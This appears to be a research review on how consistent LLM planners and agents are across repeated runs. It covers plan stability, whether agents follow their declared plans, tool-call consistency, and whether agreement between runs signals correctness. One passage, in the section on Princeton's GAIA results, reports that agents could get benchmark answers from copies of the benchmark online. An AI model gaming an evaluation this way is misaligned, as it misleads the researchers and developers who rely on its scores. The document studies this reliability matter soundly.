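*IntentCUA* (Lee, Chun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that carries out requests on a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Its planner divides a request into plan units, which correspond to sub-tasks. Each unit is a block of steps that achieves one sub-goal, and each step names an action and its object, such as typing text into the address bar.

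The planner ran five times on each of 286 test cases. A plan unit counts as consistent if its corresponding steps have a cosine similarity above 0.93 in all ten pairs of runs, so a single run that differs from the others makes the unit inconsistent.

| Test set | Test cases | Consistent plan units | Standard deviation across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (websites) | 116 | 70.3% | 8.2 points |
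| ScreenAgent (several applications) | 70 | 81.1% | 5.3 points |
| In-house (mostly local programs) | 100 | 86.2% | 7.9 points |
| All | 286 | 78.5% | 7.8 points |

Requiring all five runs to agree is a strict test. If each run had the same independent chance of departing from the usual version of a unit, a chance of about 5 percent would be enough to lower the result to 78.5 percent.

Whole plans repeat less often than single units. If the four units in a plan varied independently, all four would be consistent only 38 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues do not report how many whole plans stayed the same.

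### What the 0.93 threshold lets through

The reversed drug instruction in Frias's test would have passed a threshold of 0.93, though a different embedding model might score that pair lower. Lee and colleagues do not report how their measure scores steps known to differ, so there is no way to estimate how many real changes passed.

A very small difference in wording can seriously change the meaning. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) gives the example of two network switch commands that are identical except that one ends in 10 and the other in 1. The first allows up to ten device addresses on a port, and the second allows only one. The two commands still score 0.933 on a measure of word overlap, which is why Alsamarneh and Alhussein chose exact match. Cosine similarity uses a different scale but has the same problem.

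In the desktop test, the equivalent would be a step that types a different date or recipient. Such changes are plausible, since *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* describes agents that call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments.

The threshold can also reject harmless rewording, and it would have rejected at least one of the faithful rewrites in Frias's test. The 78.5 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low.

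Pairing the steps also adds some uncertainty. If one run leaves out the notification, it has no step to compare with the notification in the other runs. Lee and colleagues do not explain whether they count the unmatched step as inconsistent or leave it out of the comparison.

### How much of the consistency comes from stored plans

The desktop planner first uses a language model to split the request into labeled units, then searches a memory of user-approved plans. If it finds a close match, it reuses that plan and fills in the details of the current request. If the stored plan lacks one or two of the required actions, the system inserts the most common template for each from recordings of past activity. If no stored plan is close enough, GPT-4o writes a new one, using similar recorded examples as a guide.

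Five runs that retrieve the same stored plan will match even if the language model split the request slightly differently each time. Lee and colleagues do not report how often this happened or whether the memory stayed the same throughout the test. If an approved plan from the first run entered the memory, the other four runs could have reused it.

The recordings came mostly from local programs, and the planner was most consistent on the in-house tasks and least consistent on websites. The recordings may explain this difference, but websites may also offer more ways to do the same thing. The recordings cannot always have supplied an example from the right domain, because 41 of the 63 test domains did not appear in them.

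Lee and colleagues attribute the consistency to structural constraints, such as labels based on the open windows. They removed several components to see how task success changed, but they measured consistency only in the full system, so GPT-4o alone could be much less consistent.

### Fifty continuations of a correct plan

*BAR* (Du, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that plans tasks in Minecraft by working backward from the goal. To obtain a diamond pickaxe, for example, the agent first writes the last step, crafting the pickaxe. It then lists what that step requires, including three diamonds, and breaks down each of those sub-goals in the same way.

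In the stability test in *BAR*, Du and colleagues gave each model part of the correct plan and asked for the next three steps. They did this 50 times per task and counted the different three-step sequences, so the count could range from 1, if every continuation was the same, to 50, if none repeated. They present the counts in a chart and state in the text only that their agent had consistently low diversity compared with the other methods.

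Counting distinct sequences leaves out how often each one occurs. A model that wrote one sequence 49 times and another once would have a count of 2. A model that wrote two sequences 25 times each would also have a count of 2, although its next sequence would be much harder to predict.

The test also removes much of the variation a planner would normally show, because Du and colleagues chose tasks with only one correct plan and set a standard order for the few that allowed some flexibility. A second sequence therefore usually means the planner made a mistake, whereas in the project-review request a planner can swap L and S without harm.

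Supplying a correct beginning also prevents an early difference from leading to later ones. A similar test on the project review might give the planner F and L, then ask for the remaining three steps. That test would not show that the planner sometimes forgets to list the attendees.

Du and colleagues set the temperature to zero for their main planning experiments but do not give a separate value for the stability test. If it was also zero there, the counts probably understate the variety users would see at a higher temperature.

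### Decomposing work that has already happened

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem. Its system infers what a person was trying to do from the screenshots, mouse movements and keystrokes of a work session, without seeing a request, and arranges the activity into a tree of objectives and steps. This is probably easier to do consistently than planning, because the recording already contains the steps and the model only has to group and describe them.

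Jiang and colleagues ran every stage with GPT-5.4 at a temperature of 1. After the main experiment on 38 sessions, they repeated the whole process three times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the inferred tasks captured the one the person had been assigned. The average match rate was 91.2 percent with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 90.4 percent with Claude, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points for both.

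These figures measure correctness, not agreement between runs. The GPT-5.5 average and spread imply that the three runs failed on 2, 3 and 5 sessions. The number of sessions that succeeded in some runs and failed in others could therefore range from three, if the failures overlapped as much as possible, to ten, or about a quarter of the sessions, if they did not overlap at all.

Two runs can also identify the same overall task but divide it differently. The trees in the main experiment had about 20 objectives per session. Jiang and colleagues scored the quality of each tree but did not compare the trees between runs. As judges, GPT-5.5 accepted an average of 69 percent of the step descriptions in the repeated runs, and Claude accepted 90 percent. The standard deviations between runs were 5.5 and 2.0 points, so the choice of judge affected this score far more than repeating the process did.

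*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) shows structure more directly. A language-model agent turned records of earlier agent runs into reusable workflows, which are graphs of operations, decisions and text-writing steps. The agent did this three times for each of three task families, using the same records each time. The graphs for one family had 20, 15 and 19 nodes, and those for another had 13, 15 and 13.

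Turning a 20-node graph into a 15-node graph takes at least five edits, so the decompositions clearly differed. Two graphs with 13 nodes may also differ in what the nodes do or how they connect. Even so, all nine workflows solved all ten test cases that the agent had not seen. Some of the differences were in method. For instance, one workflow compared a sentence by running code, while the other two in its family used a decision step.

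*ARA* (2026) had models extract the workflow of a scientific paper ten times for each combination of paper, model and temperature, then compared the resulting graphs by edit distance. It reports substantial stability across runs. But scientific papers describe their own workflows, often in order, unlike a request such as the project review.

### Tests that measure success instead of sub-tasks

Some tests of "repeatability" check only whether each plan works. In *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a robot plan 20 times for the same object. All 40 plans were valid and succeeded, which is good evidence that the models could do this task reliably, but each model's 20 plans could still have differed from one another. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025)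 ran ten simulated household tasks ten times each, and it also measured how much performance varied rather than how much the plans did.

The closest evidence on models from late 2026 also doesn't show whether their sub-tasks differed between attempts. In *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026), models called Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra wrote programs to solve visual planning problems, with five independent attempts per type of problem. On mazes, the standard deviation of the programs' success rates was 0.45 for both Sol and Astra, as would happen if, for example, four programs solved every maze and the fifth solved none. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Astra's success rate did not vary at all. Newer models can therefore still produce very different results from one attempt to the next, at least on some problems.

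A changed plan can also cause a failure that users notice. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of people instructing a robot, six participants reported that similar prompts produced different plans. Sometimes the planner put the robot's basic movements in a different order, which left its joints in an awkward position and kept it from reaching its target. One participant succeeded on the first trial and failed on the next two "despite giving the same prompts". Some of the prompts were only similar, so differences in wording may have contributed, and the study does not report how often identical prompts led to different plans.

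### Why the results are hard to compare

The table applies the measures from four of these studies to runs A, B and C of the project review. It treats each sub-task as one plan unit or node.

| Study | Starting point | Main constraints | Test of sameness | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A request | Stored plans, 17 types of action | Every step similarity above 0.93 | At most 3 of 5 units consistent |
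| Du and colleagues | A goal and part of the correct plan | Tasks with one correct plan | Number of distinct three-step sequences | 3 distinct openings out of 3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | A recording of work | A fixed format for the tree | Match with the assigned task | Probably 3 of 3 match |
| *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* | Records of earlier runs | Three types of node | Number of nodes | 5, 5 and 3 nodes |

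The same three runs could look fairly consistent, completely inconsistent or completely consistent, depending on the test. The second test would count run B as a new sequence because of its harmless swap, just as it would count run C because of its missing steps. The third would probably pass run C, because moving the review is recognizably the assigned task even if nobody is told about it.

The constraints make comparison even harder, because a planner that chooses from 17 actions has fewer ways to vary than one that writes freely. Free wording can make a planner look very unstable, which is why a Gemma model's plan-stability scores were as low as 0.33 to 0.55 in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026). None of the four studies in the table measured consistency with and without its constraints, so they cannot separate the model's own consistency from the effect of the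 system around it.

### What nobody seems to have measured

No published test appears to give a model from late 2026 the same stated request many times, without stored plans, and compare both the content of the sub-tasks and their dependencies. The closest experiments each do only part of this. Alsamarneh and Alhussein drew up to 30 outputs for each network intent, but each output was a configuration command rather than a set of sub-tasks. *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (Keramat, Salimi and Westerlund, 2026) compared the order of sub-tasks in robot plans from four different models, which does not show whether any one model writes the same plan every time.

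A test of this kind would also need to vary the request. The desktop results cover many tasks, but they do not show whether the planner is less consistent on vague requests than on precise ones, or whether longer plans vary more. To separate harmless changes from harmful ones, people would need to label a sample of the differences. Without those labels, even a precise consistency score would not show how often a planner leaves out a sub-task that the user needs, as run C did.

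## How consistent are the actions that agents then take?

Researchers have measured the consistency of agents' actions more often than that of their plans, because actions are easier to collect and compare. An agent's software can log every tool call, and each tool has a fixed name, so a tester doesn't have to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. Many agents also never write a plan and choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so the log may be the only record of how they divided up the work.

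In the project-review request, run C's mistake would show up in the log, which would contain no call that sends a message. But logs can also differ when the sub-tasks are the same, for instance if a fuller calendar makes the assistant search three times for a free slot instead of once.

Logs can also match when the sub-tasks differ. If a planner leaves out the notification, an executor that can see the original request might send it anyway, and the log would then look complete despite the missing sub-task.

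### Whether agents follow their own plans

A September 2026 study, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents' actions matched the plans they had written. Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) worked on simulated household tasks, two sets of web tasks and a set of software bugs. Each model first wrote a plan. An executor running the same model then received the plan as part of its input and chose one action at a time, but the software did not force it to follow the plan.

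A program checked each run by matching the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step that called for an action had a match, and the matches came in the planned order. A run could include extra actions between the matched ones and still pass. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
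| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The WebArena row is the least certain, because the paper's text gives a different range, 65.6 to 69.1 percent.

Runs with longer plans passed less often. On the household tasks, 37 to 50 percent of runs passed when the plan had four or five steps, compared with 5 to 21 percent when it had six or seven. Some decline is likely because a run passes only if every step matches. If each step had an independent 80 percent chance of a match, a five-step plan would pass 33 percent of the time and an eight-step plan 17 percent. This could roughly explain DeepSeek's drop from 36.7 to 21.4 percent, but not Gemma's from 49.6 to 4.8 percent.

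People also find it hard to judge whether a run followed its plan. Two annotators reviewed 100 household runs and agreed on only 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The program agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, so the percentages in the table are rough.

Some departures from a plan are sensible responses to what the agent finds. In one example, the plan named two places where a tomato might be. The agent opened the fridge, apparently found no tomato, and took one from the countertop. If the tomato had been in the fridge, the same plan would have produced a different log.

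Agents also often succeeded without following their plans. DeepSeek completed 48 percent of the household tasks but passed the plan check in only 27 percent of runs, so at least a fifth of its runs succeeded without passing the check.

The researchers then built executors that do enforce a plan. With the best executor, DeepSeek's success on household tasks rose from 48 to 92 percent. But that executor also tried several plans, each from a fresh start, and used a language model to pick the most promising attempt, so the gain did not come only from following a plan.

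With DeepSeek, an executor that writes one plan and follows it without revision raised success on household tasks from 48 to 56 percent but lowered it on WebArena from 47 to 37 percent. The drop is perhaps because websites often differ from what the planner expected.

This study compared each run with its own plan rather than with other runs. But if most runs depart from their plans, matching logs from two runs are weak evidence that their plans matched, at least when the software doesn't enforce the plan.

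### Repeated office tasks

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks and ran each task ten times per model, 1,140 runs in all. The temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers. The agents did not have to write a plan. Their ten simulated tools, including a calendar, an inbox and a calculator, always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the model or the service running it.

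The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average tool sequence similarity of 0.87 out of 1, based on edit distance. Argument consistency, which measures how much the values they passed to the tools overlapped, averaged 0.69. Their final replies to the user matched exactly in under 5 percent of cases.

| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Distinct tool sequences in ten runs |
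|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Only Llama was clearly less consistent than the others in its tool sequences. The models' differences in argument consistency were not statistically significant. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

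The tasks were short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for easy ones and 3.0 for hard ones, which probably made the sequences look more consistent than they would be in longer work. Yagubyan also found that when two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60 percent of the time, but runs this short had few later steps where a difference could begin.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 is also hard to interpret, because argument consistency counts harmless rewording as a difference. If two runs email the same person but word the subject and message differently, the calls share only the recipient out of five distinct values and score 0.2. If the subject and message are identical but one email goes to the wrong person, the calls share two of four distinct values and score 0.5, which is a better score for a more serious difference.

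### Ambiguous requests

Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "What should I focus on this week?" They had the lowest scores on both measures.

| Category | Number of tasks | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 4 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Several tools combined | 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Looking up information | 4 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 3 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
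| Ambiguous | 4 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The 15 structured tasks together had an argument consistency of 0.72 and a sequence similarity of 0.89. It makes sense that vague requests would vary more, because an agent asked to follow up on "important things from this week" has to decide what to search for, while one asked to book a meeting with Bob at 2pm on March 2 already has most of its arguments.

Four tasks are too few to show how large the effect is in general. The difference in argument consistency is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but that calculation treats each combination of model and task as an independent result. All six models attempted the same four vague tasks, so one unusual task would affect six results. Yagubyan acknowledges that a reliable comparison would need at least ten tasks per category.

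Yagubyan also concludes that making a request clearer improves consistency more than changing the model does. The reported effect sizes don't support that ranking, because they are on different scales. Argument consistency differed by 0.74 standard deviations between clear and vague tasks, while the model accounted for 8 percent of the variance. With four vague tasks out of 19, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations also equals about 8 percent of the variance. For the consistency of tool sequences, the model accounted for 15 percent of the variance and ambiguity for about 5 percent.

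The vague tasks also differed from the structured ones in more than their vagueness. A direct test would compare "Get me ready for the investor call" with a version of the same request that listed which emails, events and contacts to look up.

### Whether differences in arguments are harmless

Yagubyan scored every run with an automatic rubric. A run counted as correct if the agent called all the required tools, certain important arguments matched expected patterns, and the final reply contained the expected information. By this standard, 77.1 percent of runs were correct.

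Correctness was higher for combinations of model and task with more similar tool sequences, at 90.2 percent for the high-similarity group and 61.2 percent for the low-similarity group. The paper describes these groups as halves in one place but gives almost the same figures for the top and bottom thirds in another, so the size of the difference is slightly uncertain.

Part of this link comes from the rubric. If an agent skips a required tool on some runs, its sequences will be less consistent, and the rubric will also mark those runs wrong. The comparison is between combinations of model and task, so it does not show that every run with an unusual sequence is wrong.

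Argument consistency correlated only weakly with correctness (0.12), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments, such as "Alice" on one run and "alice" on another, are "benign". That fairly describes many of the differences in these tasks, but the evidence that it holds generally is weak.

The rubric fails runs in which an important argument is wrong, such as an email to the wrong address or an event on the wrong date. The result therefore suggests that such errors were not the main source of variation, but it does not show that they would be harmless. Some serious errors could still pass. In one task, the agent has to tell Alice that a meeting has moved to 3pm tomorrow. The rubric checks the address and whether the message contains "3pm", so a message that said "3pm today" would pass both checks.

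The correlation for arguments is also imprecise. Judging by the reported p-values, the analysis used only about 76 of the 114 combinations of model and task. With 76, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.34. That range includes 0.32, the correlation between sequence similarity and correctness, so the link could be equally strong for arguments.

Wrong arguments in tool calls matter in customer service. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that handle airline bookings, the most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Comparing only the sequence of tool calls could miss this kind of inconsistency, because an agent might issue a refund on every run but vary the amount.

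### Longer tasks and changing conditions

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on longer and less predictable tasks than Yagubyan's. They used the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting.

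The researchers publish their combined results for the two benchmarks in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Agreement on the mix of action types averaged 0.84 (range 0.77 to 0.90), and agreement on the sequence of actions averaged 0.70 (range 0.58 to 0.78). All 15 agents scored lower on the sequence than on the mix.

Rabanser and colleagues describe this pattern as "what but not when", meaning that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary the order. The scores would also fit agents that never change the order. Suppose one run of the project review is identical to run A except that the assistant looks up the event twice. The two runs would score 0.98 on the mix of actions and 0.83 on the sequence. This 0.15 gap is close to the average gap in the study, even though the order of the shared steps is the same. Confirming that agents vary the order would require a separate score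 for the order of shared steps, such as Kendall's τ.

The average sequence score of 0.70 is well below Yagubyan's 0.87, although both studies use essentially the same formula and Yagubyan's agents ran at a higher temperature. The difference probably comes mainly from the tasks. A GAIA question can take many searches, and web content can change between runs. In τ-bench, a simulated customer replies to the agent, so a small early change in wording could change the customer's replies and then the agent's actions. Some of the variation may therefore come from the environment rather than from how the agent divided up the work.

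Agents with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how consistently they acted. The table gives four examples from Princeton. Outcome consistency measures how reliably an agent gets the same result, success or failure, on repeated attempts at the same task.

| Accuracy | Mix of actions | Sequence of actions | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 79.0% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
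| 27.6% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 16.7% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The agent with 80.0 percent accuracy varied its actions more than the agent with 27.6 percent. The least accurate agent had the least consistent actions of the 15, but its outcomes were fairly consistent because it failed most tasks every time.

Even within a single benchmark, a more accurate agent can be less consistent in its actions. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 71.5 percent accuracy that scored 0.54 for consistency in its sequence of actions, and another with 34.7 percent accuracy that scored 0.72. These figures may predate fixes that the researchers made after finding that agents could get GAIA's answers, for example from copies of the benchmark online. An agent that looked up the answer on some runs and worked it out on others would have acted very inconsistently.

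Within a model family, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task, but did not test that explanation. Run length may also contribute, since a longer run has more places where it can differ from another. Claude and Gemini models took many more actions on GAIA's harder questions than on its easy ones.

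The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. These were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their overall reliability, which includes robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success as well as consistency, improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or the flagship models released in late 2026.

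## Does agreement between runs mean the decomposition is right?

A developer who tries a planner on a new request usually has no correct decomposition to compare against, so they may treat agreement between runs as evidence that the runs are right. The reasoning is that there are usually many ways to break a request down wrongly and few ways to do it correctly, so a model that is guessing will tend to guess differently each time.

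Agreement between runs can be good evidence that an answer is right, even when the model is weak. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. Three independent runs all give the right answer with probability 0.027, and all give the same wrong answer with probability 0.007. When the three agree, they are right 79 percent of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why majority voting, which takes the most common answer, can work for a model that is usually wrong.

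But the argument fails if the errors cluster on one answer. If the same model gave the same wrong answer with probability 0.7, three runs would agree about eleven times as often, but the answer they agreed on would be right only 7 percent of the time.

### How often models repeat a mistake

On hard questions, a model often repeats the same mistake across runs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 people in a graduate course with 50 runs per question. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's runs agreed on a GPQA Diamond question, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Runs of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but when at least 80 percent did, the majority answer was wrong only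 36 percent of the time.

A smaller test by Ding, with ten runs per question, found the same problem in a newer model. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the science questions, and was wrong on 36 percent of those. A few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate all these error rates. Checking with a second model helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 questions wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice the rate expected by chance.

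*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across every sample stay as common, or become more common, as models grow. Semantic entropy misses these errors because it can detect uncertainty only when answers differ in meaning. The study's detection scores, as cited in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), were 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that did not, where 0.5 is guessing.

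Althoubi also ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, leaving the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of math problems, the smaller model's match rate rose from 38 to 51 percent. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so voting did not become clearly less useful overall.

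Extra runs may not expose a repeated mistake. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated runs by drawing independently from the answers a model usually gives to each question. For five open-weight models, this reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers. If a model tends to give a wrong answer, more runs measure that tendency more precisely but don't show that the answer is wrong.

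### Mehta's 8,000 agent runs

Mehta tested whether agreement between runs indicates correctness for agents that take several steps. The test used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from different passages. Each question came with ten passages, only two of them relevant. Four models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it.

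Mehta counted the distinct action sequences in each set of ten runs, then compared questions that had at most two sequences with those that had four or more. In the table, "consistently wrong" is the share of all 200 questions that had at most two sequences and a wrong majority answer.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Average number of sequences | Accuracy, at most 2 sequences | Accuracy, 4 or more | Consistently wrong |
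|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 9.0% |

All four models were more accurate when they acted consistently (82 to 87 percent) than when they acted inconsistently (41 to 65 percent). But questions that a model got consistently wrong made up 61 percent of Claude's errors, compared with 25 percent of Llama's. Claude was the most consistent model, and repeated runs were least likely to reveal its mistakes.

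Agreement between runs can be higher when measured by answers instead of actions, because an agent can reach the same wrong answer by different routes. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), which also used HotpotQA, accuracy was 20 percent or less on 21 of 94 questions even though at least 60 percent of runs on each gave the same answer.

### How much of the link comes from difficulty

Hard questions could cause both inconsistency and mistakes. To check this, Mehta sorted the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on its consistent questions than on its inconsistent ones. The last row gives the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy after accounting for difficulty. A negative value means that accuracy tended to be lower when there were more sequences.

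| Difficulty | Claude | GPT-5 | Llama | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (132 questions) | −0.5 | +6.8 | +11.2 | +16.5 |
| Medium (32) | +6.4 | +15.0 | +6.7 | +34.3 |
| Hard (36) | −5.8 | +8.9 | −5.6 | −4.2 |
| Partial correlation | 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.49 |

Difficulty explains much of the original 18-to-45-point gap. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3 percent of the remaining variance, so the link is substantial only for Gemini. Controlling for difficulty may overcorrect slightly, because each model's own accuracy is part of the difficulty score.

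Mehta attributes Claude's near-zero correlation to a ceiling effect, since Claude was consistently right on 68 percent of questions, which left little variation to explain. This explanation is plausible, but the result would look the same if Claude's inconsistency showed only that a question was hard.

The negative gaps on hard questions come partly from the marking. Of the 144 combinations of four models and 36 hard questions, 61 had at most two sequences, and 52 of those were marked wrong. About 30 percent of those 52 answers were right but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Under a different scoring rule, all four models were 9 to 16 points more accurate on their consistent hard questions. The consistently wrong shares in the first table are therefore probably somewhat too high.

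New requests don't come labeled as hard, so a developer can use disagreement between runs as a rough label when deciding which outputs to check. This can help even if difficulty causes both the disagreement and the mistakes. But in that case, making an agent more consistent may not make it more accurate.

### Why filtering helped more than voting

Mehta tried two ways to use three runs per question. One was to take the majority answer, and the other was to answer only when all three runs agreed.

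| Model | One run | Majority of three | When all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting gained at most 2 points. To see why, suppose a question has only one tempting wrong answer and each run is right with probability *p*. The majority of three is then right with probability

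$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Voting raises accuracy from 80 to 90 percent on a question the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 30 to 22 percent on one it usually gets wrong. It changes nothing on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Even with ten runs, Llama gained only 4.4 points, and Gemini lost 0.4.

An average can also hide the harm voting does. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of hard science problems for a small Qwen model and 66 percent for a small Llama model, yet both models' average accuracy rose slightly.

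Mehta contrasts the agents' small gains with gains of 5 to 17 points in earlier tests of single answers. He proposes that the agents' errors are systematic because an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, affects the whole run. That may be part of the reason, but the earlier tests also left more room for improvement. In one example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, voting over 40 runs raised accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

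Filtering raises accuracy by leaving some questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, a single Claude run would get about 81 right and 19 wrong. With the filter, Claude would answer 62, getting about 54 right and 8 wrong. The filter removes more than half of the mistakes, but also about 27 correct answers. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how serious a mistake would be and on who handles the other 38 questions.

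Gemini barely gained from the filter, even though its accuracy differed most between consistent and inconsistent questions. This is probably because the filter compares answers, while the consistency groups compare actions. Gemini's three runs agreed on a wrong answer about 17 percent of the time, but only 9 percent of its questions were consistently wrong by action sequence, so it must often have reached the same wrong answer through different actions. Mehta connects the small gain to the questions Gemini consistently got wrong, but GPT-5 had the same share of those and gained 8.5 points. A filter based on actions might have worked better for Gemini, which was right 86.5 percent of the time on the 61 percent of questions with at most two action sequences.

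### Longer tasks and newer models

Counting action sequences works less well on longer tasks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, ran GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B ten times on each of several hundred household, app and shopping tasks. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a task the agent usually completed above one it usually failed. The sequence count averaged 0.63 but was close to guessing (0.48 to 0.53) on the app tasks. Runs on the app tasks averaged 16 to 28 steps, so almost every run probably had a unique sequence, whether or not it succeeded.

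Their own measure averaged 0.81. It compares actions only when two runs have reached the same state, meaning the same situation with the same information. In the project-review request, suppose the state is the set of steps completed so far. Runs A and B take different steps after F but match again once both have done L and S, so they score 0.6. Runs A and C match only on F and score 0.25. The missing notification therefore lowers the score more than the harmless swap does.

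The new measure did worst on shopping, at 0.64 to 0.72, where agents behaved very consistently on some tasks that they never completed. Ma and colleagues also asked the agents how confident they were that they had succeeded, and this stated confidence scored 0.77, better than any of the older consistency measures. Mehta had found stated confidence no better than guessing, at 0.48 to 0.55. Because these results differ, we can't assume that agreement is always the better signal.

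### When runs first diverge

In Mehta's study, the runs had diverged by the second step on 18.8 percent of tasks overall, but on 50.5 percent for Llama and only 4 to 6 percent for Claude and GPT-5. Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that 60 percent of first differences fell in the first two steps. These results do not directly conflict, because Mehta's percentages are out of all tasks and Yagubyan's is out of only the cases in which runs differed. If runs diverged on 30 of 100 tasks, and on 18 of those by the second step, Mehta's method would give 18 percent and Yagubyan's 60 percent.

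Yagubyan proposes monitoring agents by comparing their first two tool calls with a reference run. Mehta's results suggest that such a monitor would predict failure poorly. Agreement at the second step predicted correct answers little better than guessing for all four models (0.49 to 0.60), although Llama's accuracy was lower when its runs diverged early (71.7 percent) than when they diverged later (85.8 percent).

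### Rankings based on one run

Variation between runs also makes it harder to tell which model is better. Mehta drew one run per question for each model, ranked the four models by accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3 percent of the repetitions, the ranking differed from the one based on all ten runs. Claude led GPT-5 by only 1.9 points and Llama led Gemini by 1.5, so most of the wrong rankings probably only swapped models with adjacent ranks. Models with larger gaps between them would be misranked less often.

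A single run can also give a misleading picture of how well a model does on a particular task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), models from the Opus and Qwen families had the same best score of 0.80 on an expense-claim task, but the Qwen model could not repeat it. A Doubao model was perfectly consistent but scored only 0.10 on each of its three runs.

### Right answers among inconsistent runs

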